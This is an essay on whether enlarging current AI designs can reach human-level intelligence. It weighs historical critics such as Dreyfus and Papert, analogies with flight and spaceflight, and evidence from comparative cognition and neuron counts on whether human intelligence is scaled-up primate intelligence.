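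Machine translation was one of Hubert Dreyfus's main examples of early success that didn't last. His 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, describes how Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, which converted a text piece by piece into another language. Researchers solved many problems in the first year, and many of them felt that a working system was close. But Bar-Hillel pointed out that they had solved the simplest problems, and that the few left were very hard. For example, a word often has several possible translations, and choosing between them depends on the context. Five government agencies spent about $20 million on the research over ten years. In 1966, a report distributed by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any.

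Dreyfus (2007) describes a later case in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. In the 1980s the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks built simple insect-like robots that relied on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. He and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would speak, use vision to handle objects and protect itself from harm. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a lack of graduate students and told Dreyfus that the project had made progress on every goal, but more slowly than expected. Dreyfus thought the project had assumed that insect and human intelligence lie on a continuum, so that making an insect robot a bit more complex was a step towards a human one. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards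 flight to the Moon.

Dreyfus noted in 1972 that progress can slow down for two different reasons. The same method may need ever more resources, just as accelerating an object towards the speed of light takes more and more energy. Or the method may be unable to reach the goal, as when someone climbs trees to reach the Moon. The scale argument could still hold in the first case, though scaling would be very expensive, but not in the second.

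### Narrow successes and general ability

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the same mistake in more recent claims. People called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution and GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as a first step into a new era of computing. Mitchell argues that such claims assume narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is the first fallacy on her list. She agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

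She describes three other fallacies. People assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines, but perception and movement have often been harder for computers than chess. They describe programs with words such as "read" and "understand", which suggest more ability than the programs have. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on the body.

These mistakes can make a narrow success look broad. For example, by 2021 AI systems had outscored people on several reading comprehension tests, and headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only limited versions of the skill, and on many, systems could find the right answers through statistical shortcuts.

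Mitchell's fourth fallacy is aimed at forecasts based on scale. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who noted that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks of the time had only billions, and was sure that "the hardware people" would close the gap. She also cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. This is a little unfair, since Carlsmith said explicitly that the right software might be very hard to create.

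Of her three examples of supposed first steps, GPT-3 now looks like a real one, since many of the systems that Scott Alexander found to be approaching day-long tasks descend from its design. Even in 2020 there was a reason to treat GPT-3 differently from Deep Blue, because it could attempt many kinds of text tasks rather than only play chess.

### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus had been criticising AI for a few years before his book came out. Papert (1968) attacked Dreyfus's early papers in a long and often rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

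Papert complained that Dreyfus treated whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some computers already played it to some degree. Dreyfus also ignored the size of the machines. Even if the early programs had failed because the computers of the time had too little capacity for their tasks, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'!"

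This is a good objection, but how much a larger computer helps depends on the task and the method. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position, and 7 for checkers. A program that considers every possibility n turns ahead has to examine about 30ⁿ sequences in chess. If its computer becomes k times faster, it can look ahead a further

log k / log 30

turns. A thousandfold increase in speed gives only about two more turns in chess, and about three and a half in checkers. Real programs did better than this by examining only plausible moves, which is an improvement in method rather than in scale.

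Dreyfus also cited a program that greater size would not have saved. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague built in the late 1950s, could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. In 1967 Newell and another colleague announced that they were abandoning it, saying that larger memories would help with one limitation but "conceptual difficulties would remain."

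Papert also complained that Dreyfus thought the field was stagnating because he mostly knew its earliest work, much of it from an anthology published in 1963. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While another of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have said this if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

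Papert also thought outsiders could easily mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. The first aviation researchers built and flew whole aeroplanes. Later, a metallurgist could make an important contribution without being able to do either. AI researchers had likewise moved on to specialised technical problems, and an outsider who looked only for intelligent machines would miss their progress.

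He was most convincing about arguments from a lack of imagination. Dreyfus had argued that computers would have trouble with context because the meaning of each word depends on the others, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither equation alone is enough to find x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. A program can likewise work on many uncertain things at once, much as transformers do with the words of a text.

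Papert divided the barriers to AI into four kinds: things no finite machine can do, things nobody knows how to do yet, things that cost too much, and a shortage of talented people. He thought Dreyfus had mistaken ordinary difficulties for the first kind. Papert believed intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and from operations on it, so he expected a truly intelligent system to be large and considered money and people the main barriers.

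He wasn't an early supporter of the scale argument, although that makes him sound like one. He was thinking of large programming projects, and he mocked people who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected or organised themselves. Modern neural networks, which start out random, are closer to what he mocked than to what he recommended. His memo shows that Dreyfus had little evidence that progress would stop near the level of 1960s programs, but it doesn't show that any particular kind of program will keep improving until it reaches human level.

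### When a first step is good evidence

Early success can be evidence of final success without proving it. Suppose someone thinks a project has a 20 percent chance of succeeding overall and an even chance of completing its first step. If they would lower their estimate to 5 percent after the first step failed, then to be consistent they have to raise it to 35 percent after it succeeded, because the two outcomes are equally likely and the estimates must average 20 percent.

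A monkey climbing a tree is no evidence that monkeys can reach the Moon, because a monkey falling out of the tree would have been no evidence that they can't. The success of large language models is evidence for the scale argument. If GPT-style models had stopped improving soon after GPT-3, as Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected they would, sceptics would have been right to count that against the argument, so they should count the continued improvement in its favour, though it is harder to say how much.

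Early success would be stronger evidence of final success if there were a good measure of the distance left. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who climbs Mount Everest as a start on a trip to the Moon. The climber gets nearly 9 of the roughly 384,000 kilometres closer, but the method stops working at the summit. Someone who tracked only the distance to the Moon would see steady progress until then. A rising test score can mislead in the same way if nobody knows whether the method behind it can reach human-level AI.

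Extrapolation is much safer when people know which quantity success depends on and roughly how much of it they need, and have reason to think the same principle will work throughout. An engineer who has lifted one person with a hot-air balloon can calculate how large a balloon would lift ten. Bar-Hillel's chess game did not meet the last condition, because the program had to switch from standard moves to calculation at the tenth move. AI researchers know that more computation reliably improves performance, but they have only rough estimates of how much human-level AI would take, and they disagree about whether it needs another principle. The history of flight is an attractive comparison because engineers once faced similar uncertainties and everyone knows how it turned out.

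### Aeroplanes and bird muscle

In *Trying to understand the root of the disagreement*, nooses claims that once the Wright brothers had flown, it was reasonable to conclude that aeroplanes would eventually compete with any bird and far surpass it. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, gives a more careful version of the argument, in which the forecast comes before the first flight.

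He imagines the same debate about AI today and about flying machines in the late 1800s. In the older debate, an optimist argues that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people could build winged machines that do the same. The optimist thinks the most important factor is how much power an engine produces for its weight, and that once engines beat bird muscle on this measure, the details should take at most a few years to work out. A sceptic replies that birds differ from machines because they flap their wings and regrow feathers. Birds also soar long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, and the sceptic says nobody understands how they do either. The sceptic adds that evolution needed a vast number of generations to produce birds.

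The modern optimist says much the same about neural networks. The key variables are the network's size and how long it is trained, and the milestone is a network as big as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. The modern sceptic replies that brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, that chemicals and cells other than neurons may also matter, and that brains can recover from damage and learn from little data.

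Kokotajlo had an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures for engines built before and around the time of the first aeroplanes. The engines' power-to-weight ratio had improved over time, and powered flight began at about the point where it matched that of bird muscle. So the optimist would have been right about flight. Kokotajlo had started writing the argument before he saw the figures, on a hunch that power-to-weight was the key variable, which makes it less likely that he chose it to fit the data.

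Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many of the engines, the bird figure comes from one species, and for many steam engines the recorded weight is that of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine makes up about half of a locomotive's weight. He doubts that correcting for this would change the results much, because the two best steam engines don't need the correction.

He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not in which decade. Even without the Wright brothers, engines would have kept improving, making the design problem easier. With engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, a very crude craft could fly, such as a U-shaped body with a rotor on each arm and a small propeller for steering.

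He claims that extra engine power makes it easier to find an aircraft design that works, and that extra parameters and training do the same for AI. He does not claim that a failed design starts to work once it is enlarged. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine 100 times as powerful. His claim is weaker than the extension premise because it allows for new designs along the way.

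The first aeroplane took a lot of design. Papert wrote in his memo that one of the Wrights' great contributions was to give up trying to make an aircraft that was stable by itself, and to build one unstable enough for the pilot to control. Nobody could have got that idea from figures on engine weight. Kokotajlo can accept this, because he thinks control turned out to be easy enough to solve in time. But if so, flight came soon after the engines were ready partly because the other problems happened to be manageable, and one case can't show how often that happens.

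### What the brain's complexity shows

Kokotajlo thinks the fact that the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood is almost no evidence that human-level AI is far off, though people often argue that it is. He argues that the human brain would look just as it does even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI.

Evolution favored clever refinements over the simple design of a much larger brain and a much longer childhood. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, make movement harder and make birth much more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before it could reproduce. Refinements could arise easily, since selection acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. Much of the brain's inborn structure may also serve some purpose other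 than making it more capable. Some of it may give the animal the right goals, since an animal with a blank but powerful brain might have no interest in survival or offspring.

The argument works well for a simple design that must be ten times larger than a brain, but less well for one that must only match the brain's size. Evolution might well have settled on the smaller design, since it would have avoided most of these disadvantages. The brain's complexity is therefore some evidence that simple designs need to be larger than a brain, but little evidence of whether they would work at that larger size.

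Kokotajlo suggests a test for objections of the form "the brain has property X and AI doesn't." The objector has to show that transformative AI needs X, and that people won't find a way to provide X soon after they have enough size and training. Aeroplanes never needed to flap, soar or take off from rough ground, and they work despite being much less energy-efficient than birds.

Mitchell cites evidence that human thought relies on the body's systems for perceiving and moving. To meet this test, she would also have to show that a machine couldn't do the same intellectual work in another way, and the human evidence doesn't establish that.

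Human-level AI is a stricter goal than transformative AI, which is Kokotajlo's concern, because it has to cover the full range of intellectual work. Transformative AI could be worse than people at some things if it were much better at others. Aeroplanes changed the world without having to meet the equivalent of the human-level standard, which would be matching birds at everything.

### Learning from little data

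Kokotajlo applies his test to what he considers one of the better objections, that people learn from much less data than AI systems do. In a weak version of this objection, transformative AI is a long way off because a person who learned as inefficiently as current AI would be severely disabled. But aeroplanes work fine, even though a bird that used energy as inefficiently as they do would probably soon die.

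He then builds a stronger version, based partly on an argument by Ajeya Cotra, to show that efficient learning is necessary. There is plenty of data on driving trucks or answering calls, but automating those jobs wouldn't transform the world. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design new chips. A system that learned these jobs much more slowly than people do would make a lot of expensive mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience, the world might have changed so much that its skills were out of date.

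The stronger version also depends on efficient learning being slow to arrive. Researchers have worked on it for decades without matching people. Larger networks learn from less data, but according to this argument, the trend implies that even networks several orders of magnitude larger than those of 2021 would learn less efficiently than people. Using computers to search for a better design might take something like the many generations evolution took. Nothing suggests that a network has to be as big as a brain to learn efficiently, so if researchers can't achieve this in small networks, they shouldn't expect it to appear in large ones within another decade.

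Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it yet. He made up its claims because they were plausible and would persuade him if true. He hadn't checked them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as persuasively that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency or control. Those arguments would have been wrong, because energy efficiency was less necessary, and control less difficult, than they required.

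Another weakness in the claim that efficient learning is necessary is that people can copy a trained AI system, whereas every human surgeon has to learn surgery separately. If an AI system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies then do that job, the experience per copy is a tenth of what a person needs. Hans Moravec had the same idea with his factory supercomputers. Copying helps much less when a job keeps changing or requires knowledge unique to each workplace. Demis Hassabis's suggestion that AI may lack continual learning concerns this kind of work.

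Since 2021, AI systems have become far more capable without learning as efficiently as people do, which supports Kokotajlo's caution. Inefficient learning has therefore been less of a barrier than the objection implies, at least for work with plenty of recorded examples.

Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive once training reaches the lifetime figure. He would like a study of other attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical. He doesn't explain in the post why size and training time should be the key variables for AI, and deliberately leaves open how to measure them. Training runs have since passed the central lifetime figure, and human-level AI did not follow as promptly as aeroplanes did.

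### Aeroplanes and the Moon

Brooks, who had worked on Cog, later became one of the most cautious forecasters in AI, and he uses flight to argue for the opposite conclusion. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, his post from about 2020, compares early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which takes a rocket, and rockets depend on different principles and equations. He argues that no improvement to today's basic architecture will get there, even in a hundred years.

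He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard it is to get away from Earth in this analogy. For planets of the same density, gravity at the surface is proportional to diameter, and so is the speed needed to escape. The standard equation for a rocket is

launch mass / final mass = e^(v/u)

where v is the speed the rocket has to reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, escaping from Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, the rocket has to weigh about 16 times as much at launch as at the end. On a planet twice as wide it would have to weigh about 270 times as much, and on one four times as wide about 73,000 times. Brooks's point is that two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would be good enough, and that people are now just as ignorant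 about what human-level intelligence requires.

Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. A reader of the post objected in a comment that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many interesting and useful systems lie between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the molecules of living things, but chemists learned to make more and more complex ones.

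Brooks and Kokotajlo both think that deep learning is a real breakthrough, that engines were what held back powered flight, and that the first working designs will improve greatly. They mainly disagree about which goal in flight is comparable to matching a person. The principle that got the first aeroplane off the ground is enough if the goal is like matching a bird, but not if it is like reaching the Moon, however good aeroplanes become.

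Aeroplanes have overtaken birds in many ways, but none has reached the Moon, so the history of flight can't show whether achieving human-level AI is more like overtaking birds or reaching the Moon. Someone who chooses the comparison with birds has already assumed something close to the extension premise, which someone who chooses the Moon has already rejected.

Nobody has shown that brains and neural networks share a principle in the way that birds and aeroplanes do, which both stay up because air flowing over their wings produces lift. This weakens the case for birds as the more natural comparison, which rests on brains also being products of evolution and on no animal having flown to the Moon. Networks don't steadily become more like brains in how they work as they get larger, but that might not matter, just as the difference between feathers and metal turned out not to matter for flight.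 To settle the question, researchers would have to find out whether abilities such as planning and lasting memory need something that today's kind of network can't provide at any size.

### Predictions that AI has overtaken

Researchers have since overcome several of the obstacles that these critics described. In the mid-1990s, people who worked on machine translation could still side with Bar-Hillel, as Macklovitch (1996) did in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. By 2021, even Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

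Bar-Hillel was also pessimistic about conversation. At the 1967 conference he told a story about a teacher who tries to train lions to converse intelligently, spends a night in their cage and is never heard from again. He said that, as far as anyone knew, only people could converse intelligently, and that nobody knew what enabled them to. He thought that if people found out, they might be able to build a machine that could do it. Engineers later trained machines to converse well without first learning what enables people to.

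*What Computers Can't Do* mentions another forecast, which looked ridiculous by the time the book came out in 1972. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program could prove theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. For Dreyfus, this was the most striking example he could find of an early success that led to nothing further. AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026, about sixty years after Gelernter's deadline.

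The critics were mostly right about the methods they examined. Engineers achieved good translation and mathematical research by replacing hand-written rules with networks that learn, not by enlarging the mechanical dictionary or Gelernter's program. These cases therefore support the view that AI can get past its obstacles more strongly than the view that an existing design only has to grow.

The perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, is a better case for believers in scale. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its own existence. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky published a book showing that perceptrons could solve only very limited types of problems, and funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary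 precursor of today's deep networks, which became powerful around 2010 thanks to huge datasets, fast chips and better training methods. Networks that can see, talk and write eventually came from this line of work, but they needed more layers and new training methods as well as far more computation.

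## Whether human intelligence is an enlarged version of animal intelligence

General human intelligence has evolved once, among the descendants of an ape. If it came mainly from a bigger brain, the extension premise has held at least once, because a brain that could already do some of what people do gained the other abilities by growing. If it required new parts, such as a special circuit for grammar, its evolution is evidence against the premise.

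### What apes and children can learn

Many psychologists have attributed human intelligence to new parts of the mind, such as grammar, imitation, reasoning about other minds or an instinct for detecting cheats. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, call these "silver bullet" theories and argue that none of them is necessary. They argue that general capacity grew instead, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time. They predict that other species will have some success at supposedly human abilities but do worse than people even on very simple tasks, and that a modest increase in capacity will make new kinds of thought possible.

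Much evidence shows that other animals partly succeed at tasks associated with human intelligence. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, and they can solve analogies if researchers first teach them symbols for "same" and "different". In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children learned the three-stage solution.

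Another project gave a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water, so he was using word order. But he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which requires the listener to keep two objects in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi think he was limited by his memory rather than his grasp of grammar.

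For the second prediction, they compare how fast species learn. In one task, the subject sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average to get 90 percent right. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In a task that involved telling sequences apart, people reached 90 percent in 30 trials and macaques in 400. People can learn to recognise 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

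A special circuit for grammar or for inferring what others are thinking wouldn't help anyone find the odd wooden block, so these results are good evidence that the human advantage is broad. They are weaker evidence that the advantage comes from size, because a better learning rule would also speed up every task. Children also have language and years of instruction. Cantlon and Piantadosi mostly infer capacity from performance because, as they acknowledge, capacity is difficult to measure directly.

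### Why four items matter

The third prediction is the most important for the scale argument because it concerns how increasing an existing capacity could produce a new ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the pattern ABAB. Someone who has seen only AB or ABA has no reason to think the pattern repeats. The repetition first shows at the fourth item, so a learner who can hold only three items in mind at once will never notice it, however long the sequence goes on.

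One test of the idea used a computer model that looks for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For abbabbabb, a short program is "write abb three times". A learner that finds such a program has discovered a rule and can continue the sequence. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can only memorise them. The model could discover rules once it could hold more than about four or five items. Analogies have a similar minimum, because "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" involves four things.

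This explains how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind, but it doesn't place the boundary between apes and people. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves report that baboons can remember sequences of four locations, and that trained chimpanzees performed within the human range when recalling the positions of five briefly flashed numerals. An animal with that much memory should be able to notice the pattern ABAB. The boundary must therefore involve longer patterns or the ability to hold several relations in mind at once, and nobody has an equally clear threshold for either.

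They also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can handle. It cannot check whether a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's if the runs can be arbitrarily long. So a little more memory can allow a new class of computation. However, the theorem is about memory that grows with the input, and every brain has a fixed size. Strictly speaking, apes and people are both limited to regular patterns, and differ in how long a pattern each can follow before running out of memory.

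### Neurons in the cortex

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has studied whether the human brain is an enlarged primate brain by counting its neurons. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that come from neurons, counts them in a small sample and uses that count to estimate the total. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, concluded that people have about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. The mathematician Alain Goriely disputes the precision of this total. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts it anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure. Even if that figure were 30 percent too high, people would still have more neurons than apes do.

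An obvious objection to explaining human intelligence by the number of neurons is that elephants have more. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping control movement. The cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number.

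This answer is a little convenient. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that cognitive ability rises with the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which would make elephants smarter than people. After the count, she and her colleagues dropped the cerebellum from the comparison. This change has some independent justification, because mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. The surplus probably serves something peculiar to elephants, such as controlling the trunk.

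Whales raise the same problem for the cortex. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported that a pilot whale has more cortical neurons than a person, and later researchers cite their figure as over 37 billion. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think such numbers are far too high. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, where an earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion from thin slices of tissue. That team had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, very few for a cortex whose density varies almost fourfold from place to place. However, the new count comes from one animal, and the team's figure of about 3 billion for pilot whales is predicted from brain weight.

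Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list these results from the suspension method:

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

The human brain fits the primate pattern only roughly. The formula for primates predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons from the brain's total mass, 50% more than the actual count, though predicting from the mass of the cortex alone gives a good match. The ranking is also limited evidence about intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that even among primates, it is unclear how much neuron counts by themselves contribute to cognitive performance. Guppies bred for larger brains seem to support the link, but a study of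 laboratory mice did not.

The table shows that a giraffe's brain weighs more than seven times as much as a rhesus monkey's but has the same number of cortical neurons. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel describes the general rule as

brain mass ∝ Nˣ

where N is the number of neurons and x is about 1.5 for rodents and 1.0 for primates. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons themselves get larger, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as heavy. Applying the rule twice, a hundredfold increase makes the rodent brain about 1,200 times as heavy and the primate brain little more than 100 times. Growth was affordable for primates because of how their brains were already built. Design therefore mattered even if the last stretch, from ape to human, was all enlargement.

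### One circuit repeated

In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, carries out the same basic operation, and that regions do different jobs mainly because their inputs and outputs differ. If he was right, extra cortex could take on new work without a new kind of circuit, so enlargement would be a more plausible route to new abilities.

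Cortical development partly fits the idea that human intelligence is an enlarged version of animal intelligence. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how the cortex starts as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Genes then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the specialized structures within each.

The most famous evidence comes from the rewired ferrets that Nick Bostrom cited in 1998. Their auditory cortex received signals from the eyes, and patches of it came to respond to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex normally do. The connections within the auditory cortex also came to resemble those of visual cortex, although nobody had altered them directly. In a later experiment, rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex badly damaged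 their ability to detect the light, so they had been using it to see.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) accepts these results but argues that people read too much into them. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so the test didn't show that they could use the new map of angles. Auditory and visual cortex also start with similar circuits, and it is unknown whether the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, could have learned the same thing. The experimenters had suggested that the primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" whatever the input.

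Makin and Krakauer also point out that many babies who have a stroke around the time of birth are left with lasting disabilities. If any piece of young cortex could take over any function, most of these children should recover well. Language is a partial exception because it can shift from the left side of the brain to the right, but it shifts to the matching regions, which already do some language processing in healthy people.

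That is a strong argument against the idea that any part of the cortex can do any job. The case for enlargement needs only the weaker claim that neighbouring or similar regions share a circuit that evolution could repeat. The ferrets provide evidence of this for the senses, but little for planning and abstract thought, which matter more here.

The cortex isn't perfectly uniform either. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report about 11,000 neurons under each square millimetre of its surface in elephants and 80,000 in people. Its proportions may also have changed, which would suggest a new emphasis on planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the prefrontal share of the neocortex at nearly 30 percent in people, 17 percent in chimpanzees and about 10 percent in small primates. Those percentages are old, though, and Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned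 the idea that the prefrontal cortex is unusually large for the size of the human brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that the front of the cortex tends to grow faster as primate brains get bigger. If so, a larger share would itself be a side effect of enlargement.

### Accumulated culture

A person has only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. If error fell with neuron number according to a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, the extra neurons would remove less than 5 percent of the error above the floor. Such a smooth curve can't explain why humans build particle accelerators while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Either there are thresholds, as Cantlon and Piantadosi believe, or something multiplied the effect of the extra neurons.

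Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people are clever mainly because of culture, the huge stock of knowledge they inherit from earlier generations. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often couldn't find food or make suitable clothes, although local people had lived there comfortably for thousands of years. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but lacked their knowledge. In the Pacific, islands with larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools, and when Britain introduced cheap post in 1840, inventions increased.

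Even some apparently basic abilities depend on culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites cross-cultural research showing that exact concepts of number, once assumed to be universal, depend on having words for numbers.

All of this evidence compares people with other people, so it can't explain why chimpanzees never accumulated a comparable culture. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that apes lack the capacity to learn one. Other primates don't reach a child's level even with more direct teaching than a child gets. Learning from others is demanding because the learner has to follow a demonstration at someone else's pace and remember it.

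The two views are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Human abilities require both a suitable brain, which the bonobo lacked despite its access to human culture, and the right culture, which the explorers lacked. Henrich thinks the need to store cultural knowledge drove the brain's threefold expansion over the past two million years. If so, a modest enlargement could have had enormous effects by making learners good enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations.

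This is fairly favorable to the case for scale, because a culture doesn't have to develop first for a language model to learn from it. The training data already contains much of what people have written down. But human societies also add to that knowledge, as many people try things out and correct one another, and enlarging a single model doesn't obviously reproduce that process.

### Inborn structure and drives

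Another objection is that animals don't learn most of what they can do. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from experience. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that evolution gives brains much useful structure, which AI researchers neglect when they rely on learning alone.

The size of the genome limits what form this structure can take. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, summarise Zador's argument together with related work on this limit. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each can take four values, which is 2 bits, so the total is about 6.4 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the target of each one among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. A full wiring list would need

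10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is more than 500,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore encode compact rules for growing a brain, and learning has to settle many of the details.

Both sides can use this calculation. Zador can say that the rules are a refined summary of what worked for many generations of ancestors. Someone who sees human intelligence as enlarged animal intelligence can answer that compact rules are easy to run for longer. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that the number of cortical neurons depends on how many founder cells an embryo has and how long those cells keep producing neurons, and that this period is longer in people than in other primates. A small genetic change could therefore have produced a much bigger cortex.

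Their more direct reply to theories of inborn structure is that apes have it too. Young children and other primates can both track objects, compare quantities, follow another's gaze and learn from associations. Structure that humans and apes share can't explain the difference between them. This is persuasive as an account of human evolution, but it implies that enlargement started from a brain that already had a lot of inborn structure.

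Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain differently. In his account, a large learning system, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing. A smaller system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and reactions, such as hunger, fear, curiosity and an interest in other people, and these determine what the large system is rewarded for learning. The second system must be small, because Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 0.7 billion neurons in people outside the cortex and cerebellum, less than 1 percent of the total.

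Byrnes's division is compatible with an explanation based on scale, since the learning system could have grown while the drives stayed much the same. But if human ancestors also became more curious, or more eager to copy one another, then a small change in the drives may explain much of the difference between human and animal intelligence, and a count of cortical neurons wouldn't measure that change. A defender of the scale view can reasonably reply that a machine doesn't need an animal's drives, because engineers choose what it learns from and what it gets rewarded for. Someone still has to find training goals that serve the same purpose, though, and a larger network doesn't supply them.

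### Apes and language models as starting points

Enlargement probably accounts for much of the difference between apes and people, with culture multiplying its effects. No one has found a distinctively human circuit that would explain all human advantages, and the human brain looks broadly like that of a large primate. This partly supports the extension premise, because it means a general learning system can gain language and abstract reasoning without a complete redesign.

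Part of this support is circular, however. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the success of larger neural networks as evidence for their theory of human evolution, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* also connects the theory to AI. A forecaster who then cites the theory as evidence that larger networks will succeed counts the same evidence twice. Only the findings about animals, children and brains are independent of the networks' success.

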